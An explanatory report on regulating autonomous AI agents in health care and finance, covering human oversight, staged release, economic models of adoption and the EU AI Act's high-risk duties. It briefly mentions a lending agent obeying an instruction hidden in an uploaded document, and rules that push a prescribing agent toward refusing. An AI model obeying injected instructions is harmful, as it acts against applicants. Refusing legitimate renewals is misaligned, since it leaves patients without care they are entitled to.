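# Regulating autonomous AI agents in critical sectors: oversight and the speed of deployment

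## AI agents, consequential decisions and the regulator's tools

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions in several steps, through software tools or machines, with limited human direction. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and drive cars, and some regulators are now considering whether to let them do work that the law used to reserve for licensed people. Regulation of AI agents covers what a company must show before it lets an agent act, what it must do while the agent runs, and who is liable when an action harms someone. Weak or late rules expose people to bad decisions, but burdensome rules also do harm, which is harder to see, by keeping a useful service from people it would have helped.

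### From answering to acting

When a patient has nearly run out of blood pressure tablets, a chatbot can tell her what the drug does and suggest that she see a doctor, but she has to act on that advice herself. A scoring model, which hospitals and banks have used for decades, uses a fixed set of inputs, such as age and past admissions, to calculate a number, perhaps her risk of a stroke in the next ten years. A doctor then uses that number to make a decision. An agent with the right permissions can open her record, find the drug and the date of her last examination, ask whether she has had dizzy spells or started another medicine, and compare her answers with the record. It then decides whether to renew the prescription and, if so, sends it to a pharmacy. Because the agent acts on its own decision, the pharmacy may have filled the order by the time a person reviews it. Utah already has a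 trial of AI prescription renewals under way.

Researchers do not agree on a definition of agents. Instead of defining them, Mohanty (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, a working paper that draws on interviews with staff at AI companies, describes five features: autonomy, tool use, multi-step action, influence on the surroundings, and adaptability. The prescribing agent has the first four, however they are interpreted. Adaptability matters to regulators because an agent with a lasting memory may change its behaviour over time, so a system that passed a test in January may behave somewhat differently in June.

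The more steps an agent takes, the more chances it has to make an error. One of Mohanty's interviewees described the risk as the chance of an error times the number of steps. If each of n steps fails independently with probability p, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to np when p is small. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 99% of the time will make at least one mistake in about 9.6% of its runs. This figure can understate or overstate the risk. If the agent misreads the dose at the start, the patient gets the wrong tablets even if every later step is correct. But some steps are themselves checks, and a good check for drug interactions makes a longer chain safer than a short one.

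### Where a person can step in

A doctor could read and approve each prescription the agent drafts before it leaves the clinic. This is called a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it takes effect. Or the agent could send prescriptions by itself while the doctor watches the outgoing orders and stops any that look wrong, which is called a human on the loop. Someone could also review last week's prescriptions and call the pharmacy to cancel a bad one, but only if the pharmacist hasn't yet handed over the medicine. The pharmacist is a further check, but usually sees only the order and not the conversation that led to it.

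These arrangements differ in their level of autonomy, or how far the system acts without a person approving each step. Engineers have long graded machines this way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting the agents companies build for their own use, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. It also cites the later levels of driving automation from the engineering body SAE as proof that such a scale can serve as a basis for regulation.

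*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy for software agents, each named after the user's role. A doctor using an agent to renew a prescription could have any of these roles. As an operator, she tells the agent to fetch the last three blood pressure readings, and it does. As a collaborator, she drafts the renewal with the agent and can take over at any point. As a consultant, she provides expertise and preferences when the agent, which leads the work, asks for them. As an approver, she receives a finished prescription that needs her signature. As an observer, she has an activity log and an emergency off switch. The approver roughly corresponds to a human in the loop, and the observer to a human on the loop. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

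Regulators need to know what an AI system can perceive and change, as well as how autonomous it is. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, call this agency and separate it from autonomy. Their scale of agency runs from drafting over supplied text, through read-only access to outside sources, to drafts and pending records that are easy to undo, and finally to payments and official filings that are hard to undo. They point out that whether someone can reverse an action depends on the action, not on who authorised it. A doctor's signature does not make a wrong prescription any easier to take back. An agent that only reads patient records at night to find overdue renewals can run with almost no supervision, but the same software would need closer supervision if it could also send prescriptions.

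A clinic can therefore give an agent more autonomy if it limits the agent's reach. If the agent places each prescription in a queue for four hours before the pharmacy receives it, errors do little harm during that time and the doctor can supervise less closely. The reasoning seems sound, but Safin and Balta support it with two worked examples from public administration and a sketched curve, which is too little evidence to determine how much autonomy is safe for a given reach.

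They also distinguish two ways of bringing a person back into the decision. A checkpoint stops the agent at a fixed step, whatever it has produced. For example, every first prescription of a blood thinner might go to a doctor. Under escalation, the agent stops itself when it judges that it can't handle the case, perhaps because the patient's answers contradict her record. Escalation takes far fewer hours of human review, but it depends on the agent noticing its own mistake, and an agent that is confidently wrong will not escalate. An inspector can verify a checkpoint from the logs, which is one reason to expect regulators to prefer checkpoints for dangerous steps.

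All of this assumes that the person really checks. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, which is called automation bias, and experiments have studied how effective human review is. Suppose the agent drafts 200 renewals a day and one of them is wrong. At thirty seconds each, the doctor spends an hour and forty minutes approving drafts, 199 of them correct, and she learns every day that approving is safe. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless approvals" among the unsolved problems of the approver level. At the observer level, they leave open what should happen after someone presses the off switch, when some prescriptions are already with pharmacies and some patients are halfway through the questions.

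### Which decisions and which sectors

A consequential decision is one that materially affects a person's health, money, work, housing, safety or legal position. Renewing a patient's blood pressure prescription is consequential, and so is refusing to renew it. Refusals must count because a rule that guards only against wrong prescriptions will push an agent towards refusing. Sending the patient an appointment reminder is usually not consequential.

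A critical sector is a field where failure causes serious or widespread harm, such as health care, finance, transport, energy and water. Not all consequential decisions are made in critical sectors. A shop that lets an agent reject job applicants, for example, makes consequential decisions outside any critical sector. An agent that adjusts pumps at a waterworks makes no decisions about particular people, but it can still leave a city without water. A flaw in a widely used agent can also do harm on a larger scale than a careless doctor, who harms only her own patients, because it reaches every clinic that runs the agent on the same day. The *Mills Review*, written for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, predicts a similar shift in finance, with risk spreading from single firms to the whole system as AI moves from recommending to acting.

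Agents are already common, but mostly with limited autonomy. Of 105 British financial firms that completed a detailed survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% had deployed agents but only 2% had broadly autonomous ones, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as initiating payments. Across industries, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

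### What people expect of a decision

People want more than accuracy from a decision about them. Societal norms here are shared expectations about how decisions are made: someone is accountable for them, the decider gives reasons and treats like cases alike, and people can appeal. In medicine, these norms also include informed consent.

For the patient with high blood pressure, the answerable person today is the doctor who signs and who can lose their licence. With an agent, responsibility could fall on the provider, which builds the system or puts it on the market, on the deployer, here the clinic that uses it, or on a doctor whose name is on the form but who never saw the case. Mohanty finds no settled framework for dividing it. A reason has to be something the patient can act on, such as that her last kidney test is fourteen months old. Equal treatment means that another patient with the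 same record gets the same answer even if he writes poor English. An appeal has to reach someone with the power to change the outcome, and reach them before her tablets run out. Consent requires that she know software is deciding and be able to decline without losing her treatment.

Some evidence suggests that people care whether a human takes part in a decision, apart from its result. Safin and Balta cite empirical work by Diebel and colleagues in which people saw decisions fully delegated to AI as procedurally less fair than decisions in which a human took part, and trusted the responsible official less as a result. But this work measures perceived fairness, and a decision might seem fair because a human signed it, even if that person never read it.

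Governments were breaking these norms with automation well before AI agents arrived. Robodebt, which the Australian government rolled out in 2016, looked for overpaid welfare benefits by comparing the income people reported each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. If the two disagreed and the person did not produce old payslips, the software divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in every fortnight. A woman who earned A$26,000 from July to December and then lost her job would average A$1,000 a fortnight, so the benefits she rightly drew from January onwards would look like an overpayment, and she would get a bill. Australian law based the benefit on actual earnings in each fortnight, so the average could not show that she had been overpaid.

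Officials had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves, but under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. Some people appealed, and from 2017 tribunal members set debts aside. The department neither contested those rulings nor changed its method, so each successful appeal corrected only one debt. The government did not concede in the Federal Court until November 2019, by which time it had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) laid much of the blame on ministers and senior officials. The software only did simple division. The harm came from making consequential decisions at scale without anyone checking individual cases, and from an appeal route that never reached the people in charge of the method.

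### The tools

Regulators can act premarket, before a company may sell or use a product, or postmarket, once it is in use. The table shows how the main tools would apply to the prescribing agent.

| Tool | What it means for the prescribing agent | When it acts | Who bears the cost | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | The provider proves safety and accuracy to an agency before any clinic may use the agent | Before deployment | The provider, through trials and fees; patients who wait | Slowest start, but one approval can open every clinic |
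| Licensing or permits | An authority lets a named operator run the agent for certain drugs or places, and can withdraw the permit | Before deployment, with a threat that lasts afterwards | The operator; the authority's inspectors | Delays each entry; growth can follow in steps |
| Duties of risk management and logging | Provider and deployer look for hazards, test for them and record each step the agent takes | Before and after | Provider and deployer, mostly in staff time | Some delay at launch, a small drag later |
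| Mandatory human decision | A doctor approves every prescription, or every refusal | After deployment, ahead of each action | The deployer, in doctors' hours | Quick launch, but doctors' hours cap the volume |
| Disclosure and appeal | The clinic tells patients that software decides, gives reasons and offers review by a doctor | After deployment, at or following each decision | The deployer; patients who spend time appealing | Slows contested cases only |
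| Regulatory sandbox | The regulator relaxes some rules for a limited time and on set conditions | During a small deployment, before general release | The firm and the regulator; trial patients carry some risk | Fast for a few; the rest wait for results |
| Incident reporting and recall | The provider reports harmful errors, and the agency can order a fix or a withdrawal | After deployment | The provider; patients harmed before anyone notices | No delay at launch, possibly a sudden stop |
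| Liability | An injured patient sues, and a court decides who pays | After harm, though the prospect affects design earlier | Whoever loses, and insurers; the patient in the meantime | No formal delay; uncertainty may deter careful firms |
| Voluntary guidance | An agency publishes good practice that firms may adopt | Before or after | Firms that choose to follow it | Almost none |

Regulatory tools that act early put most of the burden on the provider and on patients who go without the agent. Tools that act later put it on the first people harmed, because the regulator learns about the problem from what happened to them. Relying on later tools can be tolerable when someone can undo the action and the victim is likely to notice it, as with a duplicate charge on a bank card, but it is much harder to defend when the harm comes from a drug interaction.

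Testing before approval also has a statistical limit. Suppose the agent writes 300 prescriptions in a trial without a serious error. If its true rate of serious error were 1 in 100, it would still have about a 5% chance of a clean run that long (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the trial rules out only rates much above 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 clean cases, all involving patients similar to those the agent will see later. Few premarket trials could be that large. Rare harms therefore show up only in use, and regulators need logs and incident reports to detect them, however strict the approval was.

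Staged release is the usual way to join the two. The system may act more widely or freely only after it has passed set checks at the earlier stage. A doctor might approve every prescription renewal for the first few hundred patients, then review prescriptions after the agent has sent them, and only later let it handle riskier drugs. Each stage produces evidence for the next, but it also takes time. If the regulator never specifies what counts as passing, the system may never leave the first stage.

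The delay caused by such controls is poorly measured. *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 75% of 1,667 senior executives surveyed by IBM and Oxford Economics said governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. IBM sells software for governing AI, and "governance, risk or compliance" covers a company's own committees as well as the law. The 75% would also include executives whose delays stopped a bad deployment as well as those whose delays held up a good one.

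## The case for deploying early and the case for waiting

Surveys of executives can't show how much harm delaying deployment does, because the people harmed most are usually outside the company. A patient or her pharmacist can report an AI agent that renews the wrong prescription, but no incident report will mention the agent if she runs out of blood pressure tablets while it is awaiting approval.

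### What delay costs

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. His example concerns the pace of research. The loss from holding back a finished agent is easier to define. It is the difference between the help the agent would give a patient and the help she would get without it, which is large if the nearest clinic has a three-week wait and close to zero if she can ring a nurse the same day.

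Developers also learn things from deployment that they can't learn from past cases. Replaying ten thousand old cases through the agent won't show whether patients work out which answers get them their tablets, or whether doctors stop reading its drafts after the first month.

Companies also point to competition. A firm that tests its agent for another year may lose customers to one that didn't, and a country that waits may end up importing agents designed under another country's rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei makes a national version of this argument, saying that AI development should not stop, in part so that authoritarian states don't build it first. Competition between firms is arguably a better reason for regulation than against it, since a rule that binds every firm in a market puts none of them at a disadvantage. Karpf takes this view in *Who Should Pace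 the Frontier?* (2026) and calls the present race between a handful of unencumbered companies a recipe for the worst outcomes. Nobody can impose such a rule on every country, but a country that approves a prescribing agent two months later probably won't fall behind others because of the delay.

Early rules can also be the wrong rules. A definition drafted for chatbots may not cover software that sends prescriptions, and changing a statute requires new legislation, as when the European Union postponed its AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Firms may respond to legal uncertainty by building less. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting of implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. The fall in patents is a rough measure of what patients lost, because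 some of the implants that were never developed might have been dangerous.

### What waiting protects

The case for waiting starts with harms that compensation can't undo, such as a stroke. Deployment can also become hard to reverse. A clinic that hands prescription renewals to an agent may lay off the staff who used to handle them, and then it can't quickly return to the old procedure, even if the agent turns out to be dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to withdraw even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

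Shared software also makes errors more likely to occur together. Suppose each of 1,000 clinics has a 1% chance of following a dangerous dosing rule. If the clinics err independently, about ten follow the rule, and the other 990 can take over their patients and provide normal results for comparison. If all 1,000 run the same agent, there is a 99% chance that no clinic follows the rule and a 1% chance that every clinic does. The expected number is ten in both cases, but a health system can't cope with all 1,000 clinics failing at once.

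Norms may take longer to repair than software. If clinics stop employing anyone who can overturn a refusal, patients stop appealing, and the low number of appeals then looks like evidence that the agent works well. This part of the case for waiting rests more on reasoning than on measurement, and it is hard to say how long a trial would have to last before it lowered people's expectations.

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued that regulators who wait until they understand a technology's harms usually find that it has become difficult to control. Early on, control is easy, but nobody knows enough about the harms to use it well. This is Collingridge's dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, attributes the lack of early knowledge to the fact that a young technology is still changing form and that its effects become evident only as people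 deploy it, scale it up and build it into their routines. Those same routines later make the technology hard to remove. Shen (2026) argues that AI sharpens the dilemma because it develops quickly, is opaque, spreads across sectors and can set off cascading failures.

The Collingridge dilemma, often cited as an argument for caution, also counts against simply waiting, because a regulator who keeps a technology out of use may learn very little about it. Collingridge's *The social control of technology* (1980) recommends putting less effort into prediction and more into decisions that remain reversible, correctable and flexible. For the prescribing agent, that could mean permits that expire, contracts that let a clinic change supplier, and a few staff who still renew prescriptions by hand. All of this costs money, including wages for staff who will seem to have little to do as long as the agent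 works.

### Two models of learning about harm

Economists have tried to work out how fast adoption should be when nobody yet knows whether a technology is harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. A planner who cares about everyone's welfare should let a sector switch once

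N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

This version is slightly simplified and assumes a technology that suits all sectors equally well. N and O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, so the left side is the immediate gain. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is the value of what a stuck sector loses, which is the old output it can no longer produce, plus damage equal to δ times its new output, minus that new output. The discount rate is ρ, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

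Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so the right side shrinks and more sectors can switch, starting with those where the damage would be smallest. The formula also explains why faster growth can justify slower adoption, the paper's oddest result. Damage grows along with the technology, so the last term becomes very large as g_N approaches ρ, while the benefits lost to a short delay are small compared with the value of such a large future.

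In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of disaster at 20%, the average wait for it at 20 years, the chance of a sector getting stuck with the new technology at one half, and the damage at one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. At the lower growth rate, their formula implies that no sector switches for roughly the first 18 years, by which time the probability of disaster has fallen to about 9%.

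Those decades are not a forecast for prescription renewals, because the model assumes a 20% risk, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and damage greater than everything the sector produces. When Acemoglu and Lensman assume damage smaller than output, gradual adoption is still best, but in that case faster growth speeds it up. They note that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation or something else prevents misuse, and that the true values of their parameters are hugely uncertain.

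In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know a great deal about each one. Acemoglu and Lensman instead propose letting sectors with low potential damage adopt freely and barring the others until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, using the term more loosely than usual. Some version of the policy is always better than no regulation in their model, and they see their results as support for the EU's approach of setting stricter rules for high-risk uses.

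Gans reaches a different answer with a simpler model, in which a planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Applied to the prescribing agent, the model might assume that a year of full use brings benefits worth 10, but also causes damage worth 40 if the agent has a hidden flaw. The regulator thinks a flaw is 30% likely and values next year's results at 90% of this year's. Considering only the first year, the regulator should refuse approval, because the expected damage of 12 exceeds the benefit of 10. But a year of full use reveals whether the flaw exists. The regulator then withdraws the agent if it is flawed, and clinics gain another 10 if it isn't. Over the two years approval is worth −2 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 4.3, so the regulator should approve. Counting the second year raises the highest acceptable chance of a flaw from 25% to about 39%.

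That calculation requires that clinics can give the agent up. If they can't, the regulator has a reason to start small. In Gans's model the chance of discovering a flaw that exists equals the share of full adoption, so a partial rollout still teaches something. With a 20% chance of a flaw, the best first-year rollout is about 69% of full use. With a 28% chance it is about 42%, though a regulator who could learn nothing would allow no use at all. (Two formulas in the January 2024 draft contain slips in the algebra; these figures follow its payoff equations.)

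The two papers differ on whether evidence of harm depends on adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, because people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. Adopting slowly therefore doesn't slow learning. Gans calls this "lab learning". In his own version, a society learns nothing unless it adopts the technology. The table shows his results for how learning changes adoption in the first period, compared with a planner who can't learn. An optimist here is someone who would adopt even without learning more, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

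| Source of evidence | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| Time or laboratory tests | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Irreversibility alone is therefore not a decisive reason to wait, because a pessimist who can learn only from use has a reason to deploy anyway. Most agents can probably be studied both in the laboratory and in use. Gans thinks laboratory evidence carries over when the process under study stays the same outside the laboratory, as with drugs or building materials, and less well when people change their behaviour in response to the AI. Laboratory tests can show whether an agent misreads kidney results, but they are poorly suited to showing whether doctors stop checking its work. His model also doesn't justify releasing everything at once. In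 *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an article for general readers, he favours small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman name experiments in a few sectors as a topic for future work.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both kinds of learning together. Evidence arrives as a firm scales up and also as time passes, because some side effects take years to appear at any scale. In the model, the firm can never scale back down, and it is more willing to take risks than society is, either because it escapes part of the harm or because it captures a disproportionate share of the gains. The regulator may know less than the firm does. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee against the worst case. This limit caps how much the firm may expand in each period and is adjusted as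 evidence comes in. For example, a regulator might allow fifty clinics this quarter and two hundred the next if no problems appear in the logs.

The regulator sets the cap at the speed it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows. The firm may expand more slowly if it has seen something worrying, and news that makes a risk-loving firm hesitate should make everyone else hesitate too. The speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway, so a firm gains nothing by waiting for the regulator to give in. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also assume that scale never falls, which fits some agents badly, since a state can withdraw a prescribing permit.

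### When a staged release is worth its cost

A staged release applies the same idea to a single product, and a little arithmetic shows when it pays. Suppose that full release of the prescribing agent would bring a benefit b each month. A stage lasting T months keeps only a share s of that benefit, so it costs b × T × (1 − s). The agent has a serious flaw with probability p. If it does, full release would cause harm L, and the stage catches the flaw in time with chance d. Staging wins when

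d × p × L > b × T × (1 − s)

Suppose b is 10, T is six months, s is 0.1, L is 1,000 and d is 0.6. Staging then gives up 54 in benefits. If the chance of a flaw is 10%, staging avoids an expected harm of 60, so it is narrowly worthwhile. If the chance is 5%, it avoids only 30 and is not worthwhile. The break-even point is 9%, and few regulators could say with any confidence whether a new agent's chance of a flaw is above or below that.

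The inequality leaves out the harm to patients during the stage. It also counts all the later harm from a flaw caught in staging as avoided, although someone might have noticed the same flaw soon after a full release, before most of the harm was done. And it adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. The patients who wait are often those without a regular doctor, while the provider may lose only some revenue. If a less careful rival's agent is already on the market, patients may use it during the delay. L should also include damage to norms, but nobody has a good way to estimate it.

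The chance d is also constrained by how many cases the stage includes. The limit on what 300 clean prescriptions can show follows from the rule of three: if there are no serious events in n cases, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The rule comes from setting the chance of n clean prescriptions at error rate r, (1 − r)ⁿ, equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small, r ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 clean prescriptions, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. A single serious event would raise the limit to about 4.7/n. RAND used similar reasoning to estimate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety.

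If the flaw causes one serious error in 1,000 prescriptions, the chance of at least one such error in a stage of 900 prescriptions, d in the example, is about 60%. Spread over six months, 900 prescriptions is 150 a month, a tenth of a full volume of 1,500. Raising d to 0.95 takes about 3,000 prescriptions. At 150 a month, the stage would last 20 months and forgo 180 in benefit to avoid an expected harm of 95. At 500 a month, it would still last six months and forgo only 40.

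Adding patients to the stage therefore produces evidence much faster here than lengthening it, because, as Gans argues, evidence comes from use. But if the agent is flawed, widening the stage raises the expected number of serious errors from about one to three. The calculation also holds only if someone recognises an error when it happens. A stroke three months after a bad renewal may look like bad luck, and in that case a longer follow-up would help more than adding patients.

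### A developer that slowed itself

Developers can also slow down without a regulator requiring it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits human values and intentions (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The delay could grow if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

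In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) posted on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls a six-week pause "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the pause to have a much smaller effect on what AI can do. It estimates a median delay of two to three days in dangerous capabilities, since the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. The group puts more weight on Anthropic's trial rule that it will wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research. If Anthropic followed that rule throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, the group projects that full automation of AI research would come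 about two weeks later. These estimates come from a forecasting model and have wide uncertainty. Both views could be right, because a six-week pause can erase much of a company's lead while barely changing when the technology arrives.

Readers on LessWrong disagreed about how much the announcement meant. One asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the announcement were a sham, someone inside the company would probably expose it. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have about as much access as an employee, and Amodei wants the law to require such evaluators at every company building the most capable models.

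## The EU AI Act and its postponed rules for high-risk systems

The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, before AI agents were common, and modelled it on product-safety law. Companies that build AI for sensitive uses must check it against a list of requirements before they sell it, and authorities police the market afterwards. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, those used in a listed sensitive area or product. Most of those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them until December 2027 or later.

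The Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the existing definitions cover them, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Some rules already apply, and since August 2026, for example, an agent that talks to people has had to make clear it is an AI system.

### How an agent becomes high-risk

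The first step in classifying an agent under the Act is to decide whether it is an "AI system". The Act defines this as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) finds that agents meet every part of this definition. Simple software may not meet it. Robodebt's division by 26 was a fixed rule written by people, so it would probably have fallen outside the Act despite the harm it did.

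Article 6 classifies an AI system as high-risk in either of two cases. The first is when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those for medical devices and lifts, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The prescribing agent would probably fall under this case as medical software. The second is when the system has a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and essential services such as credit. An Annex III system can be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people.

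The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) would prevent companies from avoiding the high-risk label by adding a human reviewer or splitting an agent into harmless-looking parts. *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that a human reviewer doesn't change a system's purpose and so doesn't change its class. Enzai's *European Commission draft guidelines high risk AI classification* quotes a passage under which several AI systems that work together count as one.

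Classification is still hard because it depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a study in which experts could not firmly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. That study dates from 2023, before the Act's text was final, so the share may be lower now. But agents make classification harder, because the same agent can summarise contracts and screen job applicants.

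### Three companies behind one decision

Suppose a bank buys a lending agent from a software company, which built it on a language model from a large AI developer. The software company is the provider of the system and carries most of the high-risk duties. The bank is the deployer and has fewer. The developer is the provider of a general-purpose model and is subject to separate rules.

The Act divides the duties this way because each company controls different things, but it may be that none of them knows enough to carry out its share. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know how their models fail but not how customers will use them, while customers know the setting but may never learn how the models fail. Some risks arise from how the parts interact and appear only when the bank switches the agent on.

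The amended Act also splits supervision. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, except that national financial supervisors remain responsible for systems that banks provide for their own regulated services. If an AI developer sold a bank a lending agent that ran on the developer's own model, the AI Office would supervise the developer and a national authority would supervise the bank.

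No authority has to approve the lending agent before its launch. The software company assesses its own system, declares that it conforms to the Act and registers it in an EU database. Outside assessment is compulsory only in some cases, mainly for certain products and biometric systems. For most systems in Annex III, the Act therefore imposes duties that an authority can enforce after launch. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

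### An agent that decides credit applications

Imagine that the bank receives 2,000 applications for personal loans a day. The agent reads each one, fetches the applicant's credit record and bank statements, asks for missing papers, approves or refuses the loan, and pays out the money. Annex III covers AI that evaluates the creditworthiness of people, so this agent is high-risk. (Lending to companies falls outside that entry, as does fraud detection.)

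Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Testing a scoring model might involve checking how well its scores predict repayment. An agent can also fail by reading the wrong person's bank statement, following an instruction hidden in an uploaded document, or giving up on applicants who answer slowly. Even the repayment test is incomplete, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

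Under Article 12, the system must automatically record events that help people spot risks and trace what happened. If an agent took thirty steps to reach a result such as "refused, score 540", a useful log would show not only the result but also which documents the agent opened, what it asked the applicant, which tools it called and which version of the model it ran. The provider and deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, though banks follow the record-keeping rules of financial law.

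The bank's duties are mostly in Article 26. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and monitor the agent. If the bank sees a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it uses the agent. A separate article lets applicants who are significantly affected by the decision ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role in it.

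Before first use, the bank must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. Most private companies are exempt, including those that use AI to hire people, but the duty applies to credit and to life and health insurance. The bank must describe how and how often it will use the agent, which groups the agent could harm and how, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. It must send the results to the authority and update them when circumstances change. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that an occasional assessment suits a system whose behaviour can change between assessments.

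Once the agent is on the market, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance. This may be the most valuable duty for detecting discrimination, which rarely shows in a single case. Suppose the agent refuses 33% of applicants from a minority group and 30% of the rest, and that the group makes up one in twenty applicants. A reviewer reading one file at a time would not notice. An analyst would need about 2,000 applications from the minority, or roughly three weeks of data, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. The analyst would then have to work out whether the cause was discrimination or, say, a difference in income. The analysis also requires knowing who belongs to the minority, which is sensitive information. The amended Act allows providers and deployers to process such data to find and correct bias, under strict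 safeguards.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them and sooner if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so discrimination by the agent could count. The duty depends on a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Gardhouse and colleagues expect this link to be hard to establish for agents because the cause may lie in the model, a tool, the bank's settings or a combination, and the evidence may be spread across several companies.

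### When a general-purpose agent drifts into lending

The lending agent is easy to classify because its provider sold it for lending. Suppose the bank instead buys a general office agent to summarise loan files. A loan officer starts asking it which applicants look reliable. Her colleagues let it draft refusals, and some months later it is sending them, although nobody at the bank decided to deploy a high-risk system.

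Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. A bank that did this would have to write technical documentation and assess conformity for software it didn't build. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, sets out the help the original provider must give, including documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A bank that gradually starts using such an agent for lending could therefore have all the duties of a provider without a right to the information it needs to fulfil them.

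The draft guidelines also affect the original provider. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, a company could not advertise an agent that "handles all your banking work" and rely on small print that forbids credit decisions. The guidelines will not be binding, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

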